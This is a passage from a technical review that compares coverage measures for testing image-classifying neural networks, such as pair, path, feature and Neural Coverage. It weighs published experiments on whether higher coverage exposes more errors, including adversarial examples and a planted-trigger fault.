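| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 531,441 | 16,777,216 |

In the networks that Gerasimou and colleagues tested, six neurons had 64 to 486 combinations of clusters, and 12 neurons had 4,096 to 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10^25 combinations.

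Each test covers exactly one combination, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 14 percent of 69,984. The score therefore depends heavily on m, the number of neurons. In LeNet-4, ordinary test images covered 58.8 percent of the combinations for six neurons, 26.9 percent for eight and 13.5 percent for ten. A team could reach almost any percentage by changing m, and no value is obviously right.

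Gerasimou and colleagues then checked how the score responds to adversarial examples. They added adversarial images from four standard attacks to the ordinary test set, one attack at a time. As a control, they added images with random noise, which the networks still classified correctly 97.4 percent of the time on average. These are the scores for six neurons:

| Network | Ordinary images (%) | With noisy images (%) | With adversarial images, lowest to highest attack (%) |
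|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6 | 36.3 | 37.9–43.2 |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 62.8–66.5 |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.8–51.6 |

All four attacks raised the score more than noise did in all three networks. The noise control makes this result more convincing than the results for triples. But there are at most 486 combinations, so the largest rise for LeNet-5, from 47.0 to 51.6 percent, is at most about 22 new combinations.

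Some simpler measures reacted far more strongly than importance-driven coverage to certain attacks. In LeNet-5, a basic gradient attack raised neuron boundary coverage, which records activations outside the training range, from 7.6 to 40.7 percent. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, left it at 7.6 percent but raised importance-driven coverage from 47.0 to 49.8 percent. Importance-driven coverage assigns every activation to a cluster, so even a value ten times larger than any in training is placed in the highest cluster.

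Another experiment compared noise in the 2 percent of pixels most relevant to the network's answer with noise in the same number of random pixels. Noise in the relevant pixels raised the score more in all five networks tested, which included Dave-2, a network that steers a car, and an image classifier for CIFAR-10. With six neurons, the score for Dave-2 was 28.5 percent with noise in the relevant pixels and 26.0 percent with noise in random ones. For LeNet-5 the scores were 52.1 and 51.1 percent, a smaller difference than the standard deviation of nearly three points over five runs.

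Gerasimou and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure gives higher scores to meaningful variety. The reasoning is partly circular, because they used relevance propagation to choose both the neurons and the pixels. Relevance propagation traces the network's answer back through its neurons to the pixels, so we should expect changing those pixels to affect those neurons.

### Important paths

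Later path measures use relevance in a similar way. Guo and colleagues describe structure-based neuron path coverage, from 2022, which connects the most relevant neurons in successive layers into "critical decision paths" and counts how many of these paths the tests follow. Markov chain coverage, from 2025, summarises these paths as probabilities of moving from one neuron to another. It compares the probabilities for the test images with those for the training images, divides the differences into ranges and counts the ranges that the tests reach.

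*DeepCNP* describes a method that uses critical paths to generate tests. The method repeatedly alters existing images, starting with those easiest to steer onto a chosen path, and specifies in advance which label each altered image should receive. According to the paper's abstract, it finds many more defects and generates tests much more efficiently.

As with DeepCT, the targets may not cause the errors, since aiming for a particular wrong label could cause errors on any path. A comparison with randomly chosen paths would settle this.

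Causality-aware coverage, which Guo and colleagues date to 2023, deals more directly with the weakness of sign-sign coverage, which treats one neuron as influencing another whenever the two switch together. It is measured by first inferring from many runs which neurons influence which others, and then counting how many of the inferred links the tests can disprove.

### Features instead of neurons

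All the measures so far use individual neurons or groups of them. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021), Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues argue that neurons have no clear meaning by themselves and that tests should cover the features a layer has learned. In their method, a feature is a weighted sum of all the neuron values in a layer, taken before the activation function.

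The weights come from one of two standard techniques. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most over the training images, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to it, and so on. Independent component analysis finds sums that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Either can reduce a layer of 42 neurons to a few numbers per image.

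The program next divides each feature's values into intervals, such as "below 5" and "5 or above". It can also add an open-ended interval on each side for values outside the training range. It then makes the features the nodes of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Here, every feature in one layer points to every feature in the next, and the program calculates the probabilities from the test images.

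Two scores come from these tables:

- Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the tests reach with at least some small probability, averaged over the features.
- Feature-dependence coverage takes each feature after the first layer and combines its intervals with every combination of intervals in the previous layer. It is the average share of these entries that the tests reach, not counting intervals that they never reach at all as gaps.

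Berthier and colleagues give an example with three layers, two features per layer and two intervals per feature. The tests reach both intervals of every feature, so feature coverage is 100 percent. Each of the four features in the second and third layers has a table with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. Two tables are full and two lack one entry each, so dependence coverage is (8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8)/4, or about 94 percent. As with the red-nosed face, each feature has taken all its values, but some combinations have not occurred.

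Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that the tables grow exponentially with the number of features. With f features per layer and v intervals per feature, a table has v^(f+1) entries. At five intervals per feature, three features give 625 entries and ten give about 49 million. The method takes little computation only if a few features are enough to describe a layer.

Berthier and colleagues generate tests for missing entries with linear programming, but under looser conditions than DeepCT. They require only that each earlier neuron's output v be at least 0 and at least its weighted sum u, whereas DeepCT fixes each earlier neuron as on or off. The looser conditions permit other activation patterns, so the solver need not miss possible configurations as DeepCT's can, but they also let v exceed the real neuron's output. The solver's images often missed their target interval when run through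 the actual network. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the approximation in reducing neurons to features, but the loose conditions probably contributed.

They tried the method on two small MNIST networks, with 360 runs of up to 100 steps for each score. Between 10 and 60 percent of the steps produced a new test, and coverage rose in jumps separated by long plateaus. Some runs for dependence coverage stopped early because it had reached 100 percent, even though feature coverage was still incomplete. This can happen because dependence coverage ignores the intervals that no test has reached.

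The search found adversarial examples, mostly within the first 30 to 40 steps. Most came from runs that included the open-ended intervals, which suggests that pushing a single feature beyond its training range produced more of them than filling in ordinary intervals. The paper reports no adversarial rates to compare with DeepCT's 10 percent, and no control with random targets.

*A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) extends the method by giving more weight to important features. Alshareef disturbs one feature at a time and measures how much the probabilities in the Bayesian network change. Features that cause larger changes count more towards coverage. Weighted coverage was higher than unweighted coverage, and the search still found adversarial examples. The higher score is not an improvement in itself, because changing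 the weights changes what 100 percent means.

More usefully, the same thesis shows that the Bayesian network could predict image labels reasonably well after Alshareef added a node for the answer. The extracted features therefore contain much of the information that the original network uses. Disturbing some features reduced the accuracy of these predictions more than disturbing others, which supports treating those features as more important.

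### Cost, meaning and evidence

The measures differ greatly in how many items they track. For a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, the numbers are:

| Measure | Items to cover |
|---|---|
| Same-layer pairs | 18,112 configurations |
| Sign-sign coverage | 4,096 pairs of neurons |
| Cross-layer triples | 96,256 triples |
| Full-length paths | 1,048,576 states |
| Importance-driven coverage, six neurons with two or three clusters each | 64 to 729 combinations |
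| Feature dependence, three features per layer with five intervals each | 3,750 table entries |

Testing can take a lot of computation even when there are few combinations to cover. Each sign-sign pair needs two tests that differ in a precise way, and finding the second may require a solver. Importance-driven coverage needs a backward pass for every training image before testing begins, but evaluating a new image afterwards takes very little computation. As long as m stays small, it also takes the least computation of these measures to apply to an existing collection of images.

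People can't reliably interpret any of the units. An engineer can learn from a sign-sign pair that one neuron may affect another, but not what either neuron responds to. Relevance propagation is more helpful because it can highlight the pixels behind an answer, and an engineer can check whether they show the road or the sky. Gerasimou and colleagues describe the clusters as semantically different features of a neuron, but did not ask anyone to look at the images in each cluster and say what they had in common.

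The features used by Berthier and colleagues have a similar problem, because a direction in which activations vary widely may mix several visual properties or reflect something as simple as the thickness of the pen stroke. The changes in their adversarial images are concentrated in particular places, while those found with neuron targets are scattered over many pixels. This makes the changes easier to see, but it doesn't show what the feature represents. Sparse autoencoders, a newer way of extracting features, are an attempt to find units that people can name.

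Importance-driven coverage has the best-controlled evidence, because Gerasimou and colleagues compared the effect of adversarial images with that of noise and included seven other coverage measures. Sign-sign coverage has been tested on the widest range of networks, from ten small digit classifiers to VGG16, but without a control that separates the effect of the criterion from that of the search method. Triples and Bayesian features have been tested mainly on small digit classifiers, with little evidence of how well either finds errors.

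Gerasimou and colleagues did not include DeepCT among the seven measures they tested, and Sekhon and Fleming compared their results only with DeepCT's published figures. Nobody has run the measures with the same solver, images and time limit and counted the errors each one finds, so it is unknown whether any of these combinations would expose an error that same-layer pairs miss. In the small network, the measures can register different tests, but reaching a new path state does not mean finding an error.

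## Does the criticism of neuron coverage apply to combinations of neurons?

Most of the criticism also applies to pairs of neurons. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups checked whether tests with higher neuron coverage are better tests, and mostly found that they are not. Nobody appears to have run these experiments on pairs, so the conclusion about pairs is based on how the scores are calculated.

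### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites and compared their coverage with their quality. They began with two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which alter an image to make the network misclassify it. To each attack they added a penalty:

penalty = λ × (sum over layers of D(activations in the layer, uniform distribution))

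D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is large when a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity. Keeping the penalty small pulls every neuron's activity towards the layer's average and switches on some neurons that would have stayed off. At a threshold of 0.2, this raised neuron coverage by an average of 17 percent of its original value, and nearly doubled it in one network.

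Each suite had 100 images, spread evenly over the classes before the attack. The eight networks ranged from a digit classifier with 478 neurons to a photograph classifier with 563,210. Two of them steer a car. Harel-Canada and colleagues correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of the suites. Defect detection was the share of images the network got wrong. They measured naturalness with two scores normally used for computer-generated pictures. Balance was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

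| Quality | Results | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of outputs | 64 | 3 | 21 |

In the defect results, 58 percent of the correlations were weak, whether positive or negative, which shows an unreliable link more than a harmful one. Both strong positive correlations (0.7 or more) came from the same digit classifier under the same attack. In ResNet56, a photograph classifier, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, a moderate link in the direction that supporters of coverage would expect.

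The attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time without the penalty and 35 percent when it was heaviest. Part of this fall may have little to do with coverage, because any second goal competes with the goal of a successful attack. A penalty on something irrelevant, such as image brightness, would have shown how large that part was. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

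### Robustness and retraining

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that the errors earlier studies credited to high coverage more likely came from searches designed to find adversarial examples. The DeepCT experiments have the same problem because they lack controls. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li, Ma and colleagues also tested natural images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified.

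Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks, attacked each one in three ways and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for 100 networks in all. They ran the ordinary test images through every network and compared the coverage with estimates of robustness. One of these, the CLEVER score, estimates how small a change could fool the network. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. When they added adversarial examples and retrained, larger gains in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness.

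The comparison between networks is weak evidence about whether coverage is a good way to judge tests. The test images were the same throughout, so any difference in coverage came from the networks, and testing a fragile network thoroughly does not make it robust. The retraining result is more relevant, but Dong and colleagues point out that retraining differs from fixing a bug. It produces an almost new network, which may have new weaknesses.

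Yang and colleagues examined retraining more closely by replicating a 2020 study led by Yan (not the Yan whose experiments are described below). Both studies used DeepHunter, a program that rotates, blurs and brightens images and looks for changes that raise coverage. Yang and colleagues retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. They found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures, though the p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so a small benefit from the coverage-raising images remains possible. Gradient attacks also found more failures than DeepHunter, which is unsurprising because they maximise the network's error directly.

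### Comparing test sets of equal size

Coverage can rise just because a test set gets bigger. Yan, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). They started with 5,000 MNIST images that had a k-multisection coverage of 61.53 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 65.87 percent, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77 percent. Earlier researchers had added only adversarial images and treated the increase as evidence that coverage detects errors.

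The main experiment used 500 test sets of 800 inputs for each of ten pairs of network and dataset. The share of misclassified inputs in a test set varied from 0 to 70 percent. For a digit classifier, this share had almost no correlation with neuron coverage (−0.05 to 0.22, depending on the attack) and a strong negative correlation with k-multisection coverage (−0.97 to −0.85). Test sets with more errors had lower k-multisection coverage because their activations were concentrated in fewer sections.

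Yan and colleagues also included importance-driven coverage, which counts combinations of activation clusters across a few important neurons. This is the closest the critical literature comes to testing combinations. They calculated the correlation between this coverage and the share of errors for test sets that contained every class, and again for sets limited to a tenth of the classes. The correlation ranges cover four attacks.

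| Network and images | All classes | A tenth of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.53 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.77 |
| LeNet-5, clothing | −0.02 to 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | −0.77 to −0.37 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.78 to −0.71 | −0.48 to −0.33 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.20 to −0.05 | 0.50 to 0.67 |

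The score is a fairly good guide to errors when the test set contains few classes, in every network except VGG-16, but it is no guide when all classes are present. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because a cat misclassified as a dog activates some of the neurons that dogs activate. In a test set of only cats, those neurons are new, so the error raises the score, but it adds nothing if the set already contains dogs.

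This is the best empirical argument for coverage in these studies, and it fits DeepCT, which starts each search from one image and so from one class. But it does not favour combinations over single neurons, because neuron coverage also correlated positively in all 24 few-class results, from 0.38 to 0.96, and its average correlation was stronger than that of importance-driven coverage in five of the six networks.

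Yan and colleagues also ran a small trial of sign-sign coverage, which pairs neurons in adjacent layers. In VGG-16, its correlation with the share of errors was −0.54, compared with −0.58 for neuron coverage under the same attack. They left t-way coverage to future work.

| Study | Coverage measures | t-way measure included |
|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Neuron coverage at four thresholds | No |
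| Li and colleagues | Structural measures in general | None named in the abstract |
| Dong and colleagues | Neuron coverage, the DeepGauge measures, distance from training data | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Neuron coverage, four DeepGauge measures, importance-driven coverage, distance from training data, sign-sign trial | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Neuron coverage, the DeepGauge measures | No |

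Supporters of t-way coverage haven't filled this gap. Guo and colleagues list how researchers have evaluated each coverage measure, and they include DeepCT's measures only under the effects of settings and choice of layer, not among the studies that compare coverage with errors. Whether the criticism applies to combinations of neurons therefore depends on the objection.

### Test-set size and settings

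Adding a test can never lower pair coverage, so pair coverage, like neuron coverage, can rise just because the test set is larger. For pairs of rarely active neurons, this problem persists in larger test sets. Suppose that two neurons are each on for 1 percent of images, independently of each other. In a set of 1,000 images, each neuron is almost certain to be on at least once, but the chance that both are on together in at least one image is only 9.5 percent. That chance reaches 63 percent with 10,000 images, long after neuron coverage has stopped rising. Three such neurons are all on together in about one image in a million.

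Two pair scores are therefore comparable only if the test sets are the same size. A tester who sees a high score has to rule out size as the explanation before considering others, although a large set can still score badly if its images are alike, as happened with the tunnel cameras.

Neuron coverage also depends on an arbitrary threshold. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the coverage of a 54-layer ResNet fell from 99.95 percent to 20.36 percent when they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. DeepCT avoids this choice by always using zero. But the tester still has to choose t and the layers, and both can change the score a great deal.

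### Unnatural images

A search for missing pairs should be at least as likely to produce unnatural images as a search for inactive neurons. Natural images usually cover most neurons quickly, at least at a threshold of zero, but leave many more pair configurations uncovered. Some of these may be uncovered because no natural image produces them, but the search still targets them.

DeepCT limits the change to each pixel to 0.15, which provides some protection because a slightly altered 7 still looks like a 7. It's unclear how much this helps with other kinds of images. Harel-Canada and colleagues also limited pixel changes in their PGD attacks, to between 0.1 and 0.3, and still found that higher coverage usually went with less natural images. They measured naturalness on photographs, where changes of this size are easier to see than on digits.

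A tester could count only the configurations that the training images produce. This stops strange images from raising the score, but the tester could apply the same restriction to single neurons, so it gives pairs no advantage.

### Classes with a head start

Some classes activate more neurons than others. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that searching for higher neuron coverage therefore pushes images towards those classes, which makes the network's answers less balanced.

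This objection changes when it is applied to pairs. A single image always has a dense pair coverage of 25 percent, whether it activates five neurons or fifty, because inactive neurons count as much as active ones. No class therefore starts with higher coverage than another.

A bias could return with the second image. If the second image differs from the first in d of the layer's n neurons, it produces a new configuration for every pair that includes at least one of those d neurons, which adds C(n, 2) − C(n − d, 2) configurations. In a layer of 100 neurons, a difference of 10 neurons adds 945 configurations, or 4.8 percentage points of coverage. A difference of 30 adds 2,535, or 12.8 points. A search that tries to raise the score as fast as possible would therefore select images whose patterns differ most from those already covered, and some classes will differ more than others. DeepCT is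 less prone to this bias than a greedy search because it picks missing configurations at random and makes the smallest change that produces them, but nobody has measured how balanced its errors were.

The link between coverage and classes can also be useful. Yan and colleagues found that importance-driven coverage rose with the number of classes in all 24 of their results for image classifiers. Usman and colleagues tested sets of 800 digits drawn from one to ten classes. In 11 of the 14 measures and settings they tried, coverage was highest for all ten classes, while the network's accuracy stayed at around 96 or 97 percent. Sign-sign coverage was 0 percent for every set. Pair coverage would probably rise with the number of classes too, but a team with labelled images can count the classes directly. The score would be more useful for measuring variety within a class, such as different handwriting,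 which labels do not record.

### No correct value for a neuron

Nobody specified when a neuron should be on, so a neuron that is on cannot be wrong in the way that a line of code is wrong when it opens a file in the wrong mode. The same is true of a pair of neurons. Ordinary combinatorial testing uses meaningful configurations in which the program is supposed to work, such as a particular browser on a particular operating system, but nobody can say what a network is supposed to do when neurons 12 and 40 are both on.

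Testers can still find errors by judging the network's final answer, but this limits what they can conclude from a configuration in which the answer was right. Combinatorial testing assumes that inputs in the same class behave alike, so that one passed test is evidence about the rest of the class. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images are very sparse there. An input that passes may therefore share its section of the space with many that fail.

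Pairs of neurons divide the input space much less finely than the complete activation pattern does. In a layer of 64 neurons, fixing the states of two neurons leaves the other 62 free to form about 4.6 × 10^18 conceivable patterns. A correct answer on one input that produces any of these patterns is very little evidence that the network is correct on the others.

A partial remedy is to count how many tests produce each configuration, rather than only record whether any test does. Usman and colleagues built this into their measurement tool, DNNCov, because most tests exercise most neurons and covering a neuron once may reveal little. Value-value coverage, for example, was 100 percent both for clean digits and for a set in which a tenth of the images were adversarial, but an average of 35,184 pairs of images from the clean set covered each item, compared with 44,256 from the other set. For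 neuron pairs, a tester could require ten different images per configuration. This would make a high score harder to reach by accident, but all ten images could still lie in the same small part of the input space.

### Adversarial examples in place of faults

Kim and colleagues object that research on coverage has relied almost entirely on adversarial examples. Developers also worry about coding mistakes, badly chosen training settings and ordinary images that the network gets wrong. The objection applies fully to DeepCT, whose only reported errors are adversarial examples.

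The use of adversarial examples also weakens the case against coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used them, so their results show that neuron coverage is a poor guide to adversarial examples, but it could in principle be a better guide to other faults. Li and colleagues' result with natural images suggests otherwise, but it comes from a short preliminary study.

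Usman and colleagues tested one other kind of fault. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training digits, so that the network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7. Then they replaced up to a tenth of a 1,000-image test set with marked digits. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 percent, but neuron coverage hardly changed at any threshold. Neither did coverage under the four criteria that link adjacent layers, though it fell slightly for two of them, sign-value and value-sign. Coverage rose in only five settings, all from the DeepGauge family.

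Pairs might have a real advantage for finding hidden triggers like this one. Suppose the neuron that responds to the white square also responds to bright strokes in ordinary digits. Neuron coverage will already count it as covered, but the marked images may be the first to activate it together with a neuron that detects, say, the loop of a 6. If the neuron responds only to the square, neuron coverage will also detect that the marked images activate something new, and the pair adds nothing. An experiment using only the existing images and networks could settle which case is more common.

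### Gaps shared with the training data

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that better coverage measures cannot fix. Neurons reflect what the network learned from its training data, so a test set that covers them all may simply have the same biases as the training set. For example, a driving network trained without images of snow may have no neuron or pair of neurons that responds to snow, so a test set without snow could still reach full coverage.

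This applies to every measure of internal states, whatever the value of t. A team can discover such a gap only by comparing its data with the conditions in which the network will operate.

### Full pair coverage includes neuron coverage

Pair coverage is stricter than neuron coverage in the sense that full pair coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, but not the reverse. If the tests produce all four configurations of every pair, then every neuron has been both on and off. But two tests, one with every neuron off and one with every neuron on, give full neuron coverage and a dense pair coverage of only 50 percent.

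A pair can only be complete if both its neurons have switched, so a sparse coverage of s, even when incomplete, requires at least about √s of the neurons to have switched. For example, 50 percent coverage requires at least about 71 percent of the neurons.

However, stricter requirements do not necessarily find more errors. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and the neurons a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(y), and gives a wrong answer whenever x is more than 5.

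| Test set | Neuron coverage (%) | Dense pair coverage (%) | Finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (6, 6) | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 100 | 100 | No |

The second set is larger and has twice the pair coverage, but it misses the error because the error depends on how large x is. Kim and colleagues note that, in general, no theory guarantees that a stricter measure finds more faults, and experiments have not settled whether it does. They add that the comparison between measures becomes unreliable when some of the stricter requirements are impossible to meet, which is true of any requirement to cover an unreachable configuration.

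Sekhon and Fleming argue for stronger measures partly because they still found unusual behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100 percent. This shows that neuron coverage is a bad signal for when to stop testing, but not that the remaining errors occur in the combinations of neurons that the tests missed.

Pair coverage may also resemble neuron coverage in practice. In the retinal network, the number of neurons that switched determined the pair score to within a range of 1.4 percentage points. When the two measures are this closely linked, they can hardly differ much as predictors of errors. Dong and colleagues found that most existing coverage measures rise and fall together, even though their definitions look quite different. Pair coverage is most likely to add information in a layer where nearly all neurons switch but many combinations are still missing.

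### Neural Coverage

Another response to the criticism is that coverage is a sound idea but the measures have been too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues drew up the eight requirements for coverage measures mentioned earlier and proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) to meet them. Kim and colleagues explain how NLC works.

NLC has no on/off threshold. It uses each neuron's actual outputs and calculates their variance, which measures how widely they spread over the test set. For each pair of neurons, it calculates the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer of m neurons,

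NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances) / m²

Each covariance counts twice, once for each order of the two neurons. The score for a network is the sum over its layers.

Like DeepCT, NLC uses pairs of neurons within a layer. But it keeps the size of the activations, which DeepCT discards, and it has no settings to choose. Yuan and colleagues reported that it outperformed the existing measures at judging test sets and guiding the generation of new tests. In one comparison, they altered 1,000 test images with adversarial methods without changing the network's answers. They argued that this set should score lower than the 10,000 original test images, and only NLC gave it a lower score.

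Kim and colleagues accept that the test-generation experiment was properly designed but dispute this ranking, because images pushed towards a decision boundary can be useful tests even if the network still classifies them correctly. To check this, they deliberately introduced mistakes into a network to make 101 faulty versions, and counted how many each kind of test set exposed. The original images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse, though a difference of two is too small to show that they are better.

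Their main criticism is that the formula for NLC is not monotone. Adding tests should never lower a coverage score, but it can lower NLC. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

A pair of neurons shows how far NLC and pair coverage can diverge. Let each neuron output 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off:

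| Tests | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC | Dense pair coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (off, off), (on, on) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 |
| The same two, plus (off, on), (on, off) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 100 |

Adding the two missing configurations doubles pair coverage and halves NLC. NLC is higher when the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, but pair coverage also requires tests in which one is high and the other is low. In the face-and-car example, a picture of a red-nosed face might cover an important missing configuration and still lower the NLC score.

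Yuan and colleagues dealt with such drops by ignoring any test that does not raise the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose the four tests in the table are added one at a time. If (off, off) and (on, on) come first, the score reaches 0.25 and the other two tests are ignored. If (off, off) comes first and (on, on) last, the score stops at 0.167.

In real networks, the order of the test images noticeably affects the score. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks and compared the highest and lowest scores. The lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 percent below the highest for CIFAR-10, and 7.46 to 10.42 percent below it for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

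They also found that NLC has no upper limit, so a team cannot tell from the score how much remains to be tested. In the networks they examined, the last layer supplied more than 89 percent of the total, although NLC is supposed to reflect all the layers. They suggest reporting each layer separately. This would also help with DeepCT's pooled score, which wide layers dominate in a similar way.

### What it means to pass these checks

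Dense and sparse coverage are both monotone and independent of test order. Write C(T) for the set of configurations that a test set T produces. Adding a test x gives

C(T with x added) = C(T) ∪ C(x)

The symbol ∪ means that the new set contains everything in either of the two sets. A configuration already in C(T) stays there when tests are added, whichever test put it there first. Dense coverage is the size of C(T) divided by a fixed total, so adding tests cannot lower it. Sparse coverage counts the combinations whose configurations are all in C(T). Those combinations remain complete, so adding tests cannot lower sparse coverage either. The same argument applies to (p, t)-completeness. Kim and colleagues note that measures with discrete targets have these properties by design.

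The proof requires a fixed threshold. If a team counts a neuron as "on" when its activation is above its median over the test images, each new image can move that median and change the neuron's state in earlier tests, so coverage could fall. Taking the median from the training images keeps the threshold fixed.

Order can still affect which tests a team keeps. In the earlier network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), x = 2 and x = 4 both switch on both neurons but lead to different answers. A program that discards tests that add no new configurations will keep whichever of the two comes first. The final score is the same either way, but if the network is wrong only about x = 4, running x = 2 first makes the program discard the test that reveals the error.

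Unlike NLC, both scores have an upper limit of 100 percent, although unreachable configurations may keep a team from reaching it. The team therefore knows how many configurations are missing but not how many of those it could still produce.

These requirements are reasonable, but a useless measure can also meet them. A tester could ignore the network and count how many pairs of pixels have appeared in all four combinations of light and dark. That score would be monotone, independent of order and limited to 100 percent. Neuron coverage also meets all three requirements, and it performed poorly in the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues.

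Kim and colleagues recommend testing measures against many kinds of fault, including artificial ones, and using a series of test sets, each containing the one before. For pair coverage, a team could add images in batches and record after each batch how many faulty versions of the network the set exposes. Pair coverage would be worth measuring if it predicted the next faults better than neuron coverage and the number of images do. Some batches would need to add many images but few new configurations, since otherwise size and coverage would rise together and the team could not tell which mattered.

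## Should the combinations be taken from the inputs instead?

Some of these objections disappear if testers choose the parameters to combine, such as weather and traffic. Testers know what a car should do on a rainy road with oncoming traffic, but not what it should do when a particular pair of neurons is active. Several groups therefore apply combinatorial testing to the inputs and treat the network as a black box. This makes the combinations easier to interpret, but the evidence that covering them exposes more errors has many of the same gaps.

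### Scenarios that people describe

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that covering neurons is less likely to be of direct use than covering conditions that experts have described, because engineers cannot decide in advance what a neuron will respond to. They can only examine it after training, for example by highlighting the pixels that influence it, and infer a meaning. Cheng et al. add that structural methods are promoted mainly for finding adversarial examples, which may matter less as training methods with provable robustness improve.

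The same group also proposed the k-activation metric, so they evidently saw some use in internal coverage. They call their scenario method complementary to structural testing.

Their driving example has six conditions: the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), whether the road is straight or curved, whether it has one or two lanes, which lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead and whether there is one oncoming. That makes 96 scenarios, but 24 are impossible because a car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road. The remaining 72 contain 69 different pairs of condition values. Starting from five images, the program repeatedly chose the scenario that would add the most missing pairs, and a driving simulator drew it. Six new images were enough to cover all the missing pairs.

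Experts can also give each value a weight, and the product of the weights determines how many images a pair needs. If rain has a weight of 3 and curves a weight of 2, the set needs six images of rainy curves.

The weak point is the list of conditions, which omits the position of the sun. A set with full pair coverage could therefore consist entirely of images with the sun behind the car. Cheng and colleagues also report no errors found with the 11 images, so the example shows that the method can fill a table, but not that filling it helps find errors.

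### Which combinations the training data contain

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues at NIST and Virginia Tech similarly argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that MC/DC, the aviation rule behind the sign-sign criterion, does not fit neural networks because the input is what matters. Even perfect coverage of a program's structure would reveal little about how it responds to rare inputs. They mention a camera that missed a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that required two factors, and sensors that missed street signs and pedestrians because of the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun.

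These accidents are a good reason to test combinations of conditions, but they don't show that neuron combinations are useless. The objection is to measures of program structure, and Kuhn and colleagues don't compare input coverage with DeepCT or any other neuron measure.

The group applies coverage to training data as well as tests. One test with the right combination is usually enough to expose a bug in ordinary software, but a model learns from repetition, so a combination that occurs only once in the training data may have no effect on it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore measured how often each combination occurred and how uneven the frequencies were. In their pilot study, uneven data sometimes worsened performance and sometimes improved it. Standard estimates of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding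 more data did not necessarily remove it.

The study used one dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. But they complicate an earlier finding by Lanus and others, which *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarises as greater coverage leading to a better model. A team can't assume that balancing the combinations in its data will improve the result.

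There is better evidence that missing combinations can identify difficult images. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) described each MNIST image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls in a map divided into 25 squares. The map came from an autoencoder, a network trained separately from the classifier to compress and reconstruct images. They trained the classifier on 9,000 of 10,000 upright digits, rotated all 10,000, and checked which rotated images had a pair of factor values that no training image had.

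| Rotation | Images with a missing pair, out of 10,000 | Accuracy on those images (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81 | 96 |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18 | 49 |
| 90° | 3,152 | 9 | 21 |

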